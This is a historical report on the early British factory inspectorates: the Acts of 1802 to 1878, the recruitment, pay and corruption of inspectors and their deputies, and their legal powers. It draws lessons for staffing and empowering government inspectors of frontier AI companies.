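# What the Early Factory Inspectorates Teach about Staffing and Empowering AI Inspectors

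## What was factory inspection, and why compare it with the oversight of AI companies?

In factory inspection, public officials visit workplaces to check that employers obey the law on matters such as working hours, workers' ages and safety. Britain made it permanent in 1833, when Parliament provided for four salaried inspectors to enforce limits on child labour in the textile mills of the United Kingdom. Each inspector took a district and answered to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for domestic affairs. Over the following decades Parliament extended their work to nearly all of British manufacturing, and other countries borrowed from the British Acts. Governments are now trying to work out how to oversee the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a small number of researchers have begun to ask whether governments can learn from the industrial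 era.

### The mills and the children in them

The law defined a textile mill as a place where steam or water power drove the machines that made yarn and cloth. The number of mills grew quickly. Cheshire had 8 cotton mills in 1787 and 109 operating in 1835, according to UMass Dartmouth's *Number of Cotton Factories in Great Britain, 1787 and 1835* (2017). By 1835 the cotton, wool, silk and flax mills employed 355,373 people. Roughly one in six of them (55,455) were under thirteen, according to the 1841 census report, reproduced on the historical statistics site Vision of Britain.

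The first children to work in the mills were parish apprentices, paupers whom local officials bound to a master under the poor law. Owners used them because early mills stood on streams in remote valleys, where power was cheap but workers were scarce. Steam power let owners build in towns instead. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) explains that an owner who did so could hire local children without having to house, feed and clothe them. Contemporaries called these children "free".

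Children were also cheap to employ. Adult spinners often hired their own helpers, including the piecers who joined broken threads, and one witness told a parliamentary committee that a spinner would take a child for a shilling or eighteen pence before paying an older one three to seven shillings. In seventy Lancashire mills, about half of the workers under eighteen were employed by an adult worker rather than by the mill occupier (the person or firm running the mill). Parents needed the wages, or thought they did, and opponents of regulation repeatedly said that the children would starve without the work. But a magistrate named Price told the committee that parents who could not profit from small children would work harder themselves and probably earn more.

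Factory hours were long even by the standards of the time. According to an 1825 pamphlet, the working day in Manchester commonly ran from six in the morning to eight at night, and children spent many of their mealtimes cleaning the machines.

### Two Acts that almost nobody enforced

Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner, brought in the first factory law in 1802, partly, he said, because his own mills were grossly mismanaged and he had no time to put them right. The Act limited apprentices to twelve hours of work a day, phased out their night work and required that they learn to read and write. The magistrates, who were the local and usually unpaid judges of each county, were to enforce the Act and appoint two visitors every year. One visitor was to be a clergyman, and neither was to have any connection with the mills.

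The visitor scheme achieved little. Joanna Innes reports in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that magistrates in many counties appointed visitors at first, but the appointments tailed off, the visitors rarely reported, and most mill owners stopped registering, though Peel continued. Hutchins and Harrison judge the magistrates a little less harshly. They say some went into the mills and tried to improve conditions, though in an amateurish way. One complained that sixteen apprentices shared a bedroom fit for eight, but he seems never to have measured the room. By then, owners were turning to "free" children, over whom the visitors had no authority.

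The Act of 1819 covered those children, but only in cotton mills. It banned work under the age of nine and limited children up to sixteen to twelve hours a day. Robert Owen, the mill owner and reformer whose draft the Act was based on, had asked for paid and qualified inspectors. Parliament removed that provision and left enforcement with the magistrates. Six years later John Cam Hobhouse, an MP trying to strengthen the law, could cite only two prosecutions.

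Hobhouse's Acts of 1825 and 1831 barred mill owners and their close relatives from hearing factory cases as magistrates. They also cut the time for bringing a complaint from three months to two, and then to three weeks. Outsiders still had no right to enter a mill, so any complaint had to start with somebody who worked there. The law offered an informer half the fine, which meant £5 or £10. But witnesses told an 1832 committee that a worker who informed, or merely gave evidence, could find no other job in the district.

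Idle or partial magistrates deserve some of the blame they usually get for this, but the evidence in Hutchins and Harrison suggests that conscientious ones would have failed too. The people best placed to report an offence risked losing their livelihoods, and many of them employed the children in question or spent the children's wages.

### What Parliament changed in 1833

Campaigners for a shorter factory day wanted heavier punishment. Lord Ashley, who led them in Parliament, proposed prison for a third offence, and the Yorkshire agitator Richard Oastler had recommended flogging and the pillory. Neither remedy would have produced more witnesses. A government commission that toured the textile districts in 1833 proposed inspection instead, an idea that came partly from manufacturers. The commissioners observed that the mill owners who pressed hardest for inspection wanted their competitors'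 hours brought down to their own.

These manufacturers had asked for officials who lived in each locality. The commission thought that too expensive and recommended a few traveling inspectors instead. Historians later praised this arrangement for its freedom from local bias, but it began at least partly as a way to save money.

Section 17 of UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* states that mill owners had evaded the earlier laws partly because no officers were specifically assigned to enforce them. It created the four inspectors and gave them the right to enter any working mill by day or night. The visitors of 1802 had also had a right of entry on paper, so the new features were the inspectors' salary and their appointment from outside.

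The rules barred children under nine from working in textile mills, except silk mills. Children under thirteen could work at most nine hours a day and 48 hours a week, a limit that Parliament phased in by age over thirty months. Young people under eighteen could work at most twelve hours a day and 69 hours a week, with an hour and a half a day for meals, and could not work between half past eight at night and half past five in the morning. Before a young child started work, a surgeon had to certify that the child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. Children under thirteen also had to have two hours of schooling a day, which Parliament did not fund.

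The operative words of the 1833 Factory Act allowed the children to work up to nine hours a day, although the heading of the relevant section gives eight. Many accounts also give the limit as eight, among them UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, a summary for general readers. Eight hours is only the daily average for a 48-hour week of six days.

Parliament returned to the subject many times. The table combines the outlines in Hutchins and Harrison, The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act* and the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*. In the table, "fencing" means guarding dangerous machinery. A "relay system" staggered the shifts of protected workers, which made each person's hours hard to check.

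| Year of Act | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1844 | Cut children's day to six and a half hours, limited women to twelve and required fencing |
| 1847 | Limited women and under-eighteens to ten hours a day |
| 1850 | Fixed the clock hours within which women and young people could work, to stop relay systems, at the price of a slightly longer week |
| 1853 | Fixed similar clock hours for children |
| 1856 | Narrowed the fencing duty, after mill owners lobbied for the change |
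| 1867 | Took in other industries; left small workshops to local authorities |
| 1878 | Consolidated the earlier Acts and covered almost all manufacturing |

The workshop law in the second half of the 1867 entry repeated the mistake of 1802. Local authorities failed to inspect the workshops, and in 1871 Parliament gave that job to the factory inspectors.

Sources disagree about how many mills the first four inspectors had to watch. History of OSH, a website on occupational safety and health, gives about 3,000, while UK Parliament's summary gives 4,000. The higher figure looks better because it is closer to the earliest of the official returns that Karl Marx (1857) reprinted in *The English Factory System*. That return lists 4,217 mills, of which 1,819 spun or wove cotton and 1,322 wool. Marx's table dates it to 1835, but his text implies 1838, so there may have been somewhat fewer mills in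 the inspectors' first months. Four thousand is a fair round figure, or about a thousand mills per inspector.

### The same task with a different technology

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, a category that is hard to define in law. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it. Critics had pointed out that computing gets cheaper every year, so a model of the same size would soon fall below the cost threshold. The factory Acts had a similar weakness. They applied to workplaces that used mechanical power and processed certain fibres, so they did not cover a hand-loom weaver's cellar, where a child might work sixteen hours on a Friday.

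This report uses three terms for checking on AI companies. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An audit is an outside check of a developer's models, practices and claims against a stated standard. Supervision is continuous oversight by officials with standing access to the firm, as bank regulators have. A factory inspector's visit was closest to an audit, with the statute as the standard.

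Governments overseeing AI companies face a task much like the one Parliament gave its four inspectors. A few officials have to check wealthy, well-connected firms that know their own technology far better than the officials do. The developer's engineers built the model, ran most of the tests on it and keep the records. An official who wants a second opinion will often have to get it from someone who has worked for one of these companies or hopes to. The mill inspectors similarly depended on the occupier's registers and on workers who feared for their jobs. In both cases, compliance with a rule is largely voluntary if nobody outside the firm can check it.

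### Earlier comparisons, and how far to trust them

Several writers have already looked to industrial history for guidance on AI. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues from earlier technologies that regulators should target an invention's effects rather than broad fears about the invention itself. *The old AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at early electrification in the United States and Britain's nationalisation of electricity. It is based on about two weeks of research, and its authors expected many of the lessons to seem obvious to readers.

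The fullest treatment is *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review that compares Senate Bill 1047 with three older episodes. Its best example is the American steamboat. In 1838 Congress told district judges to appoint boiler inspectors but never defined a safe boiler. The judges knew little about steam, and the people who did tended to be disqualified because they had money in steamboats. In 1852 Congress wrote detailed standards and required licences for pilots and engineers, but left inspection under local control. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, blew up near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700. Congress did not put inspection under one federal service until 1871. According to the note, steamboat safety needed no further overhaul on that scale.

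The other two episodes are warnings. The American food and drug laws of 1906 concentrated on labels and did not cover whether a medicine worked, while the meatpacking companies helped shape the inspection of their own plants. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required a person to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited these vehicles to two miles an hour in towns. Parliament wrote the rule for heavy steam engines, but it stayed in force long enough to burden the first motor cars. The note concludes from all the episodes that AI regulators need technical expertise, central oversight, rules they can revise, and protection against capture, in which inspectors gradually come to serve the firms they inspect.

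The steamboat history closely resembles the British one. In both cases, the legislature left inspection to local appointees, saw it fail and then created a central service, which is decent evidence against purely local enforcement. The other lessons have weaker support, since the note chose its cases largely because they went wrong, and failures alone cannot show which features lead to success. The note sets out to show only that people believed the Red Flag Act cost Britain its lead in motor cars. Its three episodes also leave out the factory inspectorate, whose day-to-day work inspecting hostile firms is unusually well documented.

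A historical comparison is useful for learning how an arrangement fails. The informer's reward of 1831 looked sensible, and the reason it failed is relevant to anyone designing protection for whistleblowers at an AI company. But the comparison can't show how often a given design will work. It also can't prove that the inspectors caused any improvements during their time, because wages, machines and public opinion were changing too.

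The people who wrote the record may also have been biased. The economist W. H. Hutt, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) reprints, suspected that state-employed inspectors had a vested interest in keeping "the supposed horrors of unregulated industry" before the public. The suspicion is reasonable in general, but it doesn't fit the first inspectors well. In 1835 they reported that they could find no deformity or shortened life among children who worked twelve hours a day, and three of the four wanted twelve-year-olds to be allowed those hours. Hutchins and Harrison lean the other way from Hutt. Their book opens with a preface by the socialist Sidney Webb, who was campaigning to extend factory law to more trades. Even the mill counts come from forms that the mill owners filled in.

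## How were factory inspectors chosen, trained, paid and disciplined?

Ministers filled the four new inspectorships by patronage, as they filled most public posts in 1833. They set no examination and gave the men no training. Over the next 25 years the inspectors introduced written rules, expenses, promotion and entrance tests for their deputies, several of whom had proved idle or corrupt.

### Four men with friends in government

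The first inspectors were Leonard Horner, Thomas Howell, Robert Rickards and Robert Saunders. The Short-Time Committees, in which workers campaigned for a shorter factory day, expected little of them. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, quotes a committee member in Birstall who called Howell "a briefless lawyer", Rickards "a broken down merchant" and Saunders "a poor aristocrat". The same member described Horner only as an intimate friend of a Lieutenant Drummond.

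The jibe was unfair to Howell, who had been a judge, but it was right about how the men got their posts. Early in 1833 Horner called on Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor. He had heard that the government was planning several measures and hoped his friends would think him qualified to work on one of them. They gave him a seat on the commission that toured the textile districts that year, and in November an inspectorship. According to Martin's *Leonard Horner*, the Home Secretary let Francis Jeffrey, the government's chief law officer in Scotland, choose the inspector, and Jeffrey chose Horner. Brougham and Jeffrey belonged to the same circle of Edinburgh Whigs, the party then in power, and Horner had known both since his youth. One newspaper called the appointment "Brougham's last job", using "job" to mean a favour at public expense.

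### Leonard Horner before and after Lancashire

Horner was 48 and had already had several careers. He had studied moral philosophy, mathematics and chemistry at Edinburgh, then spent about 25 years in his father's linen business, with an unhappy spell as an insurance underwriter at Lloyd's. In his spare time he became a geologist good enough for the Royal Society to elect him at 28. From 1827 he ran the new University of London as its Warden. He had attendants record which students came to lectures, and once withheld a professor's salary until he personally received the right form. Nine professors asked the university's council to abolish his office. He was suffering from chronic indigestion when he resigned in 1831.

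Parts of this experience were useful for factory inspection, though none of it was training for the job. Horner understood a textile business from the inside, wrote clearly and was used to collecting evidence. Martin argues that the imperious manner that ruined him at the university served him well in the mills, where he had to enforce an unpopular law on many people who hoped he would let it lapse.

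Historians disagree about what Horner believed when he started. Cawood presents him as a convert to factory regulation. In May 1833 Horner wrote to his daughter from the Gloucestershire mills that he had never seen so many "rosy cheeked, well fed, well clothed children" and that any interference there was sure to do harm. His first district covered Scotland, Ireland and the far north of England, and critics there accused him of sympathising with the owners. In 1836 Rickards resigned because of ill health and Horner took over Lancashire. Within five weeks he reported 596 mill inspections, a pace possible only with his deputies' help, and began prosecuting 114 owners. By 1840 he was telling a fellow inspector that he had not met six mill owners who showed any sympathy for improving their workers' lives.

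Martin thinks Horner already approved of government intervention in 1833, since he would hardly have taken the post otherwise. That argument is weak, because Horner had been asking his friends for government work of almost any kind. The letter from Gloucestershire is better evidence of his views, though it concerned prosperous mills in one county, and he could have thought the law unnecessary there without opposing it everywhere. Most likely he arrived with an open mind and a good opinion of manufacturers, and lost the good opinion in Lancashire. Ministers could not have predicted this from his record, and he would have looked like a safe choice if they had wanted a quiet inspector who got on with the owners.

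### A thousand pounds a year, less travel

Each inspector received £1,000 a year, a gentleman's salary and about what Horner had earned as Warden after paying for the house that went with that job. But the inspectors had to cover their own travel and lodging out of it, in districts that took days to cross. They even struggled to get stationery. When Horner needed registers for owners to record the children's hours, he went to a printer himself.

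Under this arrangement, an inspector saved money by staying at a mill owner's house instead of an inn. In the early years all four inspectors routinely dined and stayed with owners, and accepted help such as the use of a carriage. Many workers naturally took this hospitality as a sign that the inspectors were on the owners' side.

They seem to have been wrong about Horner. He continued to have breakfast and dinner with the larger manufacturers on his tours of Lancashire, but he also prosecuted them. Henry Ashworth, a cotton manufacturer near Bolton, wrote in 1836 that Horner was fining heavily in every town and that "even the most respectable do not escape". The next year Horner took Ashworth's firm to court, although the two men belonged to the same statistical society. When Horner retired in 1859, a delegation of workers told him he could have left with a far more substantial testimonial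 than theirs if he had deliberately overlooked what certain employers were doing.

Horner's wealth also helped him stay independent. He had a private income and left almost £18,000 when he died, so a mill owner had little to offer him. An inspector who lived on his salary alone would have felt the cost of every journey. Workers who saw an inspector's carriage arrive from the owner's house could not tell whether he had private means or depended on his salary.

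### Deputies who took money

An inspector with a thousand mills could visit only some of them, so his deputies made most of the visits. The deputies were called superintendents until 1844 and sub-inspectors afterwards, and Howell described them as "a sort of factory police". They were badly paid and collected fines in cash. Cawood thinks the Home Secretary probably chose many of them through patronage, so an inspector often had to work with men he had not picked.

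By December 1836 Horner had five superintendents in his new district, and two of them soon caused trouble over fines. John Heathcote was slow to account for money he had taken from Rylands' mills after a prosecution that month. Charles Trimmer appeared to be pocketing the fines from a case in Macclesfield. Both men also refused to carry out Horner's instructions and received official cautions in 1837. Trimmer, whom a crowd had mobbed near Oldham in his first months, lost his post in 1847 after a conviction for assault.

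Daniel Webster, a superintendent under Saunders, became notorious for favouritism and corruption. He kept his job by twice persuading the Home Secretary to move him to another region. The second move, in 1839, put him under Horner, and in less than a year he lost his job for taking money from mill owners. The Home Secretary, Lord John Russell, then appointed William Miles, who did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed. Russell only then accepted Woods, the candidate Horner had wanted.

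The cases of Heathcote and Trimmer show what could happen when an underpaid official handled cash far from his superior. Better pay and clearer rules were a sensible response. Webster and Miles posed a different problem, because the person who saw their work every week had no power to choose or remove them. A corrupt deputy with access to the minister could start again in another district.

### The repairs

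Horner began by sending his superintendents detailed written instructions in August 1837. They were never to claim or accept any share of a penalty, and they were to let it be known that they had no personal interest in bringing a prosecution. Informers had once kept half the fine, so a prosecuted owner could easily suggest that the official accusing him was doing it for the money. The instructions did not stop bribery, as Webster's case showed two years later, but a dishonest superintendent could not claim that nobody had told him the rules.

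In 1844 Horner persuaded the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, to let the deputies reclaim travel costs at fixed mileage rates, with twelve shillings for personal expenses when they stayed away from home. In April 1864 an MP complained that sub-inspectors still got only twelve shillings a night, while other departments paid fifteen or, in some cases, a pound. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Home Secretary Sir George Grey answered that mines inspectors received the same and that he had no reason to think it too little.

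The inspectors also won pensions for themselves and their deputies, who joined the government's superannuation scheme in about 1850. A pension gives an official something to lose if he is caught in misconduct, though a small pension can keep him at work too long. Horner delayed retiring for about two years because he thought the terms inadequate, and left at 74 on £550 a year.

Rewards for good work were introduced at about the same time. A deputy who showed "zeal and merits" could rise to senior sub-inspector on higher pay, and in 1853 Lord Palmerston agreed to pay of £350 for long and meritorious service. By 1864 length of service seems to have counted for more. The new scale Grey described had five classes, starting at £300 and reaching £500 after thirty years, and only two of the twenty sub-inspectors could be in the top class at once.

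A good deputy could also hope for promotion. Alexander Redgrave joined the inspectors' London office as chief clerk in 1844 on £150 a year, became a sub-inspector in 1847 and replaced Saunders as inspector in 1852. Robert Baker, one of Horner's original five superintendents, replaced Howell in 1858. In 1850, however, the government appointed an outsider as inspector, Captain John Kincaid, a celebrated veteran of Waterloo. He had done well as an inspector of prisons, and the other factory inspectors had recommended him.

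All this cost money at a time when governments of both parties were trying to spend less. The inspectorate's budget more than doubled between 1834 and the mid-1840s. In 1847 it was £11,614, about a third of which went on the four inspectors' salaries. Much of the increase paid for more deputies, so not all of it was the cost of keeping inspectors honest.

The power to dismiss took the longest to settle. UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* gave the inspectors a permanent London office but left the Home Secretary to appoint and remove its clerks, and the Treasury to set their pay. In 1859, a few months before he retired, Horner found that a sub-inspector named Graham was corrupt and demanded his resignation without first asking the Home Office, which angered two successive Home Secretaries. Cawood treats the episode as the precedent that gave inspectors the right to dismiss for gross misconduct,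 while Martin treats it as an example of Horner's habit of exceeding his powers. Both descriptions fit, because Horner acted before anyone had granted inspectors that right. Formal disciplinary procedures spread through the civil service only later in the century.

### Why experience of factories counted against a candidate

Until 1853 a deputy needed a patron to nominate him. In the mid-1850s the government created the Civil Service Commission to test nominees for all departments, and its first report showed that the general standard was low. The Spectator's *Civil Service Examinations* reported in March 1856 that the examiners had rejected nearly a third of those who sat a pass examination because they lacked basic skills such as spelling, arithmetic and writing.

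The factory inspectors already required more than that. Their office was one of only four departments whose candidates had to pass in ten of the commissioners' twelve subjects. The Home Office itself had "nothing yet fixed". Some other departments also required "good moral character", but the inspectors did not. Cawood suspects that this requirement helped to hide favouritism.

However, the inspectors refused to let the commissioners test candidates on the law, even though the office existed to enforce a statute. They objected that a law paper might restrict the choice to gentlemen educated for the legal profession. They evidently thought that a capable man could learn the Factory Acts after he was appointed, and that a wide field of candidates mattered more than already knowing the Acts.

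The inspectors were wary of hiring people with industrial experience. The commissioners' report recorded that people "already familiar with the factory system" had "made the worst sub-inspectors". Cawood doesn't give the reasons for this remark, but he quotes it when describing the inspectors' efforts to keep out candidates who were not impartial. Concern about impartiality is the most plausible explanation, since a man who knew mills well had usually worked for a mill owner, and might have friends in the trade or hope to return to it. The inspectors also wanted impartial doctors to certify children's ages, and in 1845 insisted on men "in whose independence reliance can be placed".

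There may have been a second reason. In the 1850s a sub-inspector spent much of his time checking ages, hours and registers, which required persistence and accurate paperwork more than an understanding of spinning machinery. Someone from the trade brought knowledge the job rarely used and loyalties that could do harm. If this was a reason, the finding would be less reliable for work in which an outsider cannot recognise an offence. Checking whether machinery was properly guarded was already becoming work of this kind.

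The finding is also somewhat suspect, because it was the opinion of a few senior men about a small number of deputies, and they were gentlemen who may have preferred to work with other gentlemen. Horner had spent half his working life in the linen trade, although as a merchant. Later in the century trade unionists argued the opposite, that inspectors ought to have practical experience of working conditions, and Home Secretaries came to agree at least in part. In February 1881, according to Hansard, the Home Secretary had the examination waived for one appointment to give "the artizan and operative classes" a share in the civil service, but stressed that this was a single exception. Hansard also reports that in 1888 another Home Secretary told the Commons a post had stood empty for some months because his nominee, who had practical experience of factory work, could not pass a new examination.

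New inspectors learned on the job by going round with experienced ones, and were still doing so in 1906. By then candidates also sat a paper in factory law and sanitary science, but the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, dismissed it as a test of "book-knowledge". Hansard (1906) records his explanation that inspectors would in future take that examination after two years' work, when it could test what they had learned in practice. The office would choose people for general ability and examine them on the law once they had used it, which was close to what the inspectors of the 1850s had wanted.

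### How many officials, and for how many workplaces?

The four inspectors usually said to have policed the mills of the United Kingdom also had deputies. Martin gives the number of deputies at five dates. The table adds the number of inspectors, which fell to two in the early 1860s.

| Year | Inspectors | Deputies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1845 | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| 1864 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
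| 1868 | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| 1878 | 1 | 55 | 56 |

The 1864 figure agrees with the twenty sub-inspectors mentioned in Parliament that April. The 1833 figure is harder to reconcile with the five superintendents Horner had in December 1836, because that would leave three for the rest of the United Kingdom. The total had probably begun to rise by then.

The number of workplaces per official more than doubled between the 1830s and 1868, even though the staff tripled. The inspectorate had twelve officials in 1833, and a return from the 1830s, reprinted by Marx in *The English Factory System*, listed 4,217 mills, or about 350 per official. According to Hutchins and Harrison, the inspectors were responsible for some 30,000 workplaces by 1867. The staff numbered 37 the following year, which meant about 800 workplaces each.

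The inspectors' workload grew much heavier in 1871, when Parliament made them responsible for small workshops and the number of workplaces jumped to 110,000. The staff then numbered somewhere between 37, the figure for 1868, and 56, the figure for 1878, so each official had between 2,000 and 3,000 workplaces. Many were single rooms that took little time to inspect, but an inspector had to find them first, and some were in remote districts. The department created a new grade of junior sub-inspector to help. Even so, visits to the larger factories lapsed while the staff searched for workshops, and the inspectors complained that they found less regularity in nearly every factory they entered. Once inspected, a workshop was unlikely to be visited again for some years.

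### James Stuart and the missing chief inspector

When Rickards resigned in 1836 and Horner moved to Lancashire, James Stuart, another of Brougham's protégés, took over Scotland. University of Toronto's *Stuart, James (1775-1849)* reports that he mortally wounded Sir Alexander Boswell in a duel over a satirical article and was acquitted at trial. He later fell into debt, resigned as a government collector and sailed for America. After returning, he published a successful account of his travels and edited a newspaper. The same entry dates his inspectorship to 1833, but he filled the vacancy Rickards left, so it must have begun in 1836.

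When Stuart found an offence, he preferred to protest informally to the owner rather than prosecute. He called these protests "remonstrances". This alone would not make him lax, because Horner also dealt with many lesser offences through personal influence and promises, and generally went to court only when persuasion had failed or seemed hopeless. A low number of prosecutions can also be a sign that owners are obeying the law.

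Stuart did more damage by interfering in his colleagues' districts. After they had won convictions, he lobbied two Home Secretaries, Graham and Grey, to reduce the penalties. He publicly defended mill owners' right to employ children in relays. He also called meetings at the London office when Horner was away, so that Saunders and Howell would settle on milder decisions than Horner would have accepted. An owner convicted in Lancashire could therefore cite an inspector who thought the sentence too harsh. Contemporaries often suggested that Stuart was open to bribery or social influence, and Martin calls him "lax and possibly corrupt", but the evidence amounts only to suspicion.

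Nobody below the Home Secretary could correct an inspector, because each was sole head of his district and the four had no chief. Ministers usually consulted Horner first, and in a letter of 1842 Graham called him "the Inspector-General of Factories", but no such office existed. The inspectors were partly responsible for the lack of a chief, since they opposed suggestions in the early 1840s to put the department under central direction. In January 1848, having no agreed rank, they disputed the seating order at their meetings. They had been sitting alphabetically, which gave Horner the first seat. Stuart moved to change this, and they drew lots, which gave him the first seat and Horner the third. Stuart kept his post until he died in 1849, thirteen years after his appointment.

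Horner's standing kept the arrangement working for another decade, despite mill owners' attempts to have him removed. Within about a month of his retirement, his three successors proposed to stop the reporting of minor accidents to save paperwork, against his express wishes. By 1864 only Redgrave and Baker remained as inspectors, and they spent much of their time fighting over who was senior. A Home Office inquiry in 1868 found "great quarrelling and disorganisation in the office" and censured both. The inspectorate was then in the middle of the largest expansion in its history, and someone needed to decide how to divide tens of thousands of workplaces among a few dozen men.

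Martin's explanation of the feud, which puts more weight on the inspectorate's structure, is better than Cawood's, because Redgrave and Baker were quarrelling about seniority and a formal order of rank would have settled that. She suggests that Horner had made an unworkable system work for so long that governments saw no need to change it. She also faults the early inspectors, Horner included, for keeping every important decision to themselves. Horner personally chose which cases to prosecute, which one man could do with five deputies but hardly with twenty or thirty. Cawood blames the feud on careerism, which he sees as an unintended product of the civil service reforms of the 1850s. Redgrave and Baker had both risen through the ranks, and the chance of promotion does give people something to compete for.

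A royal commission reached much the same view in 1876. It strongly criticized the independent inspectorships and recommended a single chief inspector. Redgrave took the new post when Baker retired in 1878. Trade unionists thought him a "masters' man" with a powerful patron, but his reforms eventually made the department more efficient.

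## What powers did the law give factory inspectors?

In the 1833 Act, the UK Parliament gave each inspector powers usually held by different officials. He could enter a mill, question the people in it, write rules for its owner and, as a magistrate, fine the owner. His deputies had almost none of these powers, and the fines were low. In 1844 Parliament took away the inspectors' power to judge and most of their power to make rules, and in return made offences much easier to find.

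### Entering a mill and questioning people

An inspector could enter any mill, and any school attached to it, at any hour of the day or night while the mill was running. He had no clear right to enter a building that he only suspected was a mill.

Once inside a factory, an inspector could question the children and anyone else about their condition, work and schooling, and bring whatever helpers he chose. He could summon people to give evidence on the spot or elsewhere, and put them on oath. He had a magistrate's authority over constables and could send one to fetch a witness. He could do all this without waiting for a complaint. A witness who ignored a summons or refused to be examined could go to prison for up to two months, even if he was a worker who feared losing his job for talking.

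The deputies had a much weaker right of entry. They could go into the schoolroom, the counting-house (the mill's office) and any other part of the premises except the parts "used for manufacturing Processes", where the children worked. A deputy could read the register of hours, but he could not check it against the children at the machines unless the occupier let him in. Since deputies made most of the visits, this was probably the most damaging gap in the Act.

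One provision partly made up for this by making the occupier liable if a child on the nine-hour day stayed on the premises any longer, even without evidence that the child had been working. The provision did not cover yards open to public view, or schoolrooms or waiting rooms without machinery. In principle, a deputy could check compliance by standing at the gate and counting the children in and out.

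### Making rules for a whole district

The inspectors could make any rules and orders necessary to carry out the Act without a minister's prior approval, and these bound everyone subject to the Act. An order covering several mills took effect a week after its second weekly appearance in a local newspaper, and an employer who broke it faced the same fine as for breaking the Act. Parliament required the inspectors of the four districts to meet at least twice a year and make their rules as uniform as practicable.

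The Act required inspectors to order every mill to keep a register of its children, showing their sex, hours and absences through sickness. Inspectors could copy these registers and order an occupier to record or send in almost any other information about the work. They could also choose a school for a child whose parents had not picked one, and make the employer deduct up to a penny in the shilling from the child's wages to pay for it.

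Their power over surgeons was less definite. Any local surgeon or physician could certify a child's age, but an inspector or magistrate had to countersign the certificate within three months. An inspector who refused had to give written reasons, and the parents could take the matter to the local magistrates free of charge. Rickards, the first inspector for Manchester, named the only surgeons whose certificates would count there. According to Hutchins and Harrison, the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, refused to support this use of authority, but the government later gave way. Rickards then extended the system across his district, and the other inspectors copied it.

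Horner had less success with a rule that surgeons should judge a child's age from strength and appearance alone. A complaint about it reached Lord John Russell, by then Home Secretary, in January 1837. Hansard's *HC Deb 20 March 1837 vol 37 cc665-7* records that the government's law officers thought the rule went against the spirit of the Act, and that Russell ordered Horner to follow their opinion. Russell thought Horner had only been trying to prevent fraud. Lord Ashley, the leading campaigner for shorter hours, had planned to raise the matter in the Commons, so objections to inspectors making law did not come only from the mill owners' friends.

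The episode shows that an inspector's rules were binding only until someone persuaded the Home Secretary to seek a legal opinion on them. It did not change Horner's mind. Martin finds that in 1852 he was still telling his surgeons to go by appearance and to accept documents only in disputed cases, an instruction she thinks was probably illegal.

### Judging and fining

Any case under the Act could go before a single inspector or a single magistrate. The specimen forms printed with the Act included wording for a conviction on the inspector's "own View", so he could see an offence, convict the owner and set the fine without hearing another witness. He could order a constable to find him a room to hear cases in. A convicted owner could appeal only in a case of forgery, and could not have the case moved to a higher court.

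These were strong powers, but the penalties attached to them were weak.

| Offence under the 1833 Act | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Employer breaks the Act or an inspector's order | £1 to £20, with a discretion to go lower |
| Anyone wilfully obstructs an inspector | Up to £10 |
| Parent, or anyone else benefiting from a child's wages, where the child works illegally | £1, unless not wilfully at fault |
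| Anyone forges or knowingly uses a false certificate | Up to two months in prison |
| Witness ignores a summons or refuses to be examined | Up to two months in prison |

An owner could go to prison for overworking children only if he failed to pay the fine and his goods were not worth enough to cover it. The maximum fine for obstructing an inspector was half that for an ordinary offence, so an owner with something serious to hide might risk less by keeping the inspector out than by letting him in.

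Other provisions limited the penalties a persistent offender could face. The law allowed only one penalty a day for each type of offence, apparently however many children were involved. Whoever brought a complaint had to give the owner written notice within fourteen days of the offence. An owner who repeated the same offence before receiving that notice owed only one penalty. An inspector responsible for a thousand mills would often arrive too late to act on anything but the most recent breach.

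Section 31 also let the inspector or magistrate reduce the fine below £1, or discharge the offender altogether, if the offence was "not wilful nor grossly negligent". They didn't have to show this leniency, but the possibility gave every owner a reason to plead ignorance. Section 30 went further. If an agent or workman had broken the law without the owner's knowledge, the court was to convict that person instead of the owner. In many mills adult spinners hired their own child helpers, so the owner could easily blame the spinner.

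Hutchins and Harrison report that magistrates reduced fines so readily that it was often more profitable to overwork children and pay the penalty than to obey the law. The usual fine was £1, the statutory minimum, and people around Rochdale called it the "sovereign remedy" after the gold coin worth that amount.

Parliament had also made the magistrates less independent. The 1833 Act repealed Hobhouse's ban on mill owners and their close relatives hearing factory cases without replacing it, so for the next ten years a mill owner could lawfully try another mill owner.

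### Reporting to the Home Secretary

Each inspector had to keep minutes of all his visits and report to the Home Secretary at least twice a year on the state of the mills and the children in them, and on whether owners were obeying the law. From 1836 to 1844 the inspectors reported every quarter. They used the reports to point out defects in the Act and propose remedies. Hutchins and Harrison think bad factory law resulted more from ignorance of workers' lives than from reluctance to improve them.

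The Home Office had an early rule against using the reports to argue about controversial questions. Horner persistently broke it, and the Home Office often told him to revise his drafts. In 1856 he refused to revise a draft in which he accused certain magistrates and manufacturers of deliberately flouting the purpose of the law on dangerous machinery.

The power to report was weaker than the power to fine, but it gave inspectors a part in writing the laws they enforced. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (2009) cites the historian Parris, who found that Victorian inspectors took a leading part in legislation, including laws that developed their own powers. For example, Horner drafted the 1844 Act, according to Cawood.

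### The exchange of 1844

The new Act stopped inspectors from sitting as magistrates or making general rules for mills, though Parliament wrote many of their existing rules into it. After that, a new rule for mill owners generally needed an Act of Parliament, apart from a few matters such as guidance for surgeons. Hutchins and Harrison say the rule-making power passed to the Home Secretary, but the section they cite covers only the management of the inspectors' office and the duties of its staff.

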